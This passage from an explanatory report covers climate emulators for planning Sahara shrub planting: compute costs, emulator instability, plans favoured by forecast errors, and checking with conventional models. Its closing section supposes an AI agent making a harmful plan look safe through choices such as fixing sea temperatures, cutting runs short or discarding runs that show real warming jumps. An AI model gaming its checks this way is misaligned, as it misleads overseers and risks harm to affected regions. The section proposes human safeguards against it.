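If the planner compares 1,000 plans and runs each one 30 times for 200 years, it simulates 6 million years in total. The runs without planting add only 6,000 more years, because all the plans can share them.

| | CM4 | SamudrACE |
|---|---|---|
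| Published speed | 16 years a day on 6,399 cores | 1,500 years a day on one graphics processor |
| Time for 6 million years | 375,000 days, or about 1,030 years | 4,000 days, or about 11 years |
| Hardware to finish in 40 days | About 60 million cores | 100 graphics processors |

The conventional model, CM4, clearly takes too much energy to run for this job, but the emulator is practical. Duncan and colleagues report that it uses 3,750 times less energy. Some of that saving comes from the emulator's much coarser ocean grid.

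The planner could use fewer runs for El Niño. If it discards the first 100 years of each run, when the ocean is still adjusting, 30 runs leave 3,000 years. By the earlier formula, a 13% change in the strength of El Niño would then equal about seven standard errors. With five runs, it would still equal nearly three, and the total would fall to a million simulated years.

An emulator can also become unstable over many simulated years. Clark and colleagues ran their new emulator for 1,000 years in each of four climates, and three of the runs stayed stable. In the other, the upper atmosphere lost nearly all its water in year 506, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years. The cause is still unknown. One event is too few to give a reliable rate, but if such a jump happened once in every 3,500 simulated years, a plan's 30 runs would contain one or two jumps. A planner that based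 its penalty on the largest difference in any run would then penalize most plans for warming that their shrubs didn't cause.

These estimates leave out training. SamudrACE was trained on a single unchanging climate, and Duncan and colleagues don't expect it to handle changed conditions. The planner would need a version trained on conventional simulations with many different amounts and layouts of shrubs. The modellers should vary the shrubs independently of everything else, as Clark and colleagues did with carbon dioxide. If 20 runs of 200 years were enough, which is a guess, CM4 would need 250 days to produce them.

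### Plans that score well because the forecast is wrong

An emulator whose errors are small on average could still mislead the planner badly. The planner chooses the plan with the best score, and a plan can score well either because it does little harm or because the emulator underestimates its harm.

As a toy calculation, suppose that all the plans earn the same reward and have a true deviation of 0.5, and that the emulator's error varies from plan to plan with a standard deviation of 0.1.

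| Toy numbers: plans compared | Forecast deviation of the chosen plan | True deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

With β at 10, comparing 1,000 plans cuts the expected penalty from 5 points to 1.8 without making anyone safer. Extra runs don't help if the emulator makes the same error about a plan every time. In practice, some plans would be less harmful than others. If the true deviations also varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen plan would have a true deviation of about 0.27, much better than average, but a forecast deviation of 0.04.

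Leaving a component out of the forecaster is worse than random error because it always favours plans whose side effects pass through that component. Suppose one layout of shrubs causes a deviation of 0.4, all through the atmosphere. Another layout brings the same rain but causes a deviation of 0.2 through the atmosphere and 0.6 through the ocean. If the forecaster holds sea temperatures fixed, the planner counts only the atmospheric deviation and chooses the second layout, which does twice as much harm, whatever the value of β.

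A related failure appeared in a geoengineering experiment. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the seas by 4 °C in a simple physics-based model of the atmosphere. An optimiser then chose how much to cool five bands of ocean so that the land returned to its original temperature.

When the goal was the average land temperature, the optimiser put the most cooling at the equator, which dried out the tropical rain belt. The model had forecast this drying correctly, but the optimiser's score didn't include rain. When the goal was instead the right temperature in each place, the optimiser spread the cooling more widely, removed about 92% of the land's warming and brought rainfall close to normal.

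NeuralGCM and the emulator LUCIE also concentrated the cooling at the equator when the goal was the average, so following the majority result of the three models would have led to the harmful plan. Dubey and colleagues recommend judging interventions on quantities outside the optimiser's objective. For the Sahara, a designer could leave a few variables, such as river flow in Brazil, out of the penalty and use them only to check the chosen plan.

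### Screening, checking and AI agents

The planner could use an emulator to narrow 1,000 plans to ten, then check those with a conventional model. Five 200-year runs for each of the ten plans, and five without planting, come to 11,000 simulated years. CM4 could complete them in about 690 days, or 69 days on ten times as many cores.

If the conventional model is accurate, new runs would correct the example's forecast from 0.04 to about 0.27. But if that model is the emulator's parent, the runs can reveal only the errors that the emulator created. To find errors the emulator inherited, designers would also need a conventional model from a different family.

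The models used to check a plan also need the components that the emulator lacks. Dubey and colleagues replayed their best plan in LUCIE and NeuralGCM, where it restored both temperature and rain better than uniform cooling did. That is encouraging, but all three models take sea temperatures as given and the replay lasted one year, so the test couldn't reveal a slow ocean response.

Screening can also discard a good plan because the emulator overstates its harm. *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (2023) describes a planner that searches for low-emission land use with a learned predictor, which overestimated emissions in some regions. A planner relying on that predictor could avoid those regions unnecessarily. To estimate how often screening rejects good plans, the designer could also run a few randomly chosen rejected plans through the conventional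 model.

If all ten finalists fail the check, the planner could retrain the emulator on the results and search again. Each repetition makes the check less independent, because the planner is looking for plans that pass it. The designer should keep at least one model out of this loop until the end.

An AI agent might choose the model, write the code, start the runs and interpret the output itself. Duncan and colleagues already used language models to generate some of their code. An agent could make a harmful plan look safe without falsifying anything. Fixing sea temperatures saves a lot of computing but sets the effect on El Niño to zero. Stopping after 50 years saves more but misses any later changes in the ocean. Discarding a run with a sudden jump in temperature is sensible if the emulator has malfunctioned, but if the plan has crossed a real threshold, it removes the evidence of serious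 harm.

When people choose the models in advance, they should therefore also choose the models' components, the length of the runs and the rules for discarding runs. They should keep every discarded run and do the final check with a model that the agent can't use. The agent should report "not simulated" for each effect that the chosen model can't represent, because the penalty formula would count a deviation of zero as evidence of safety.
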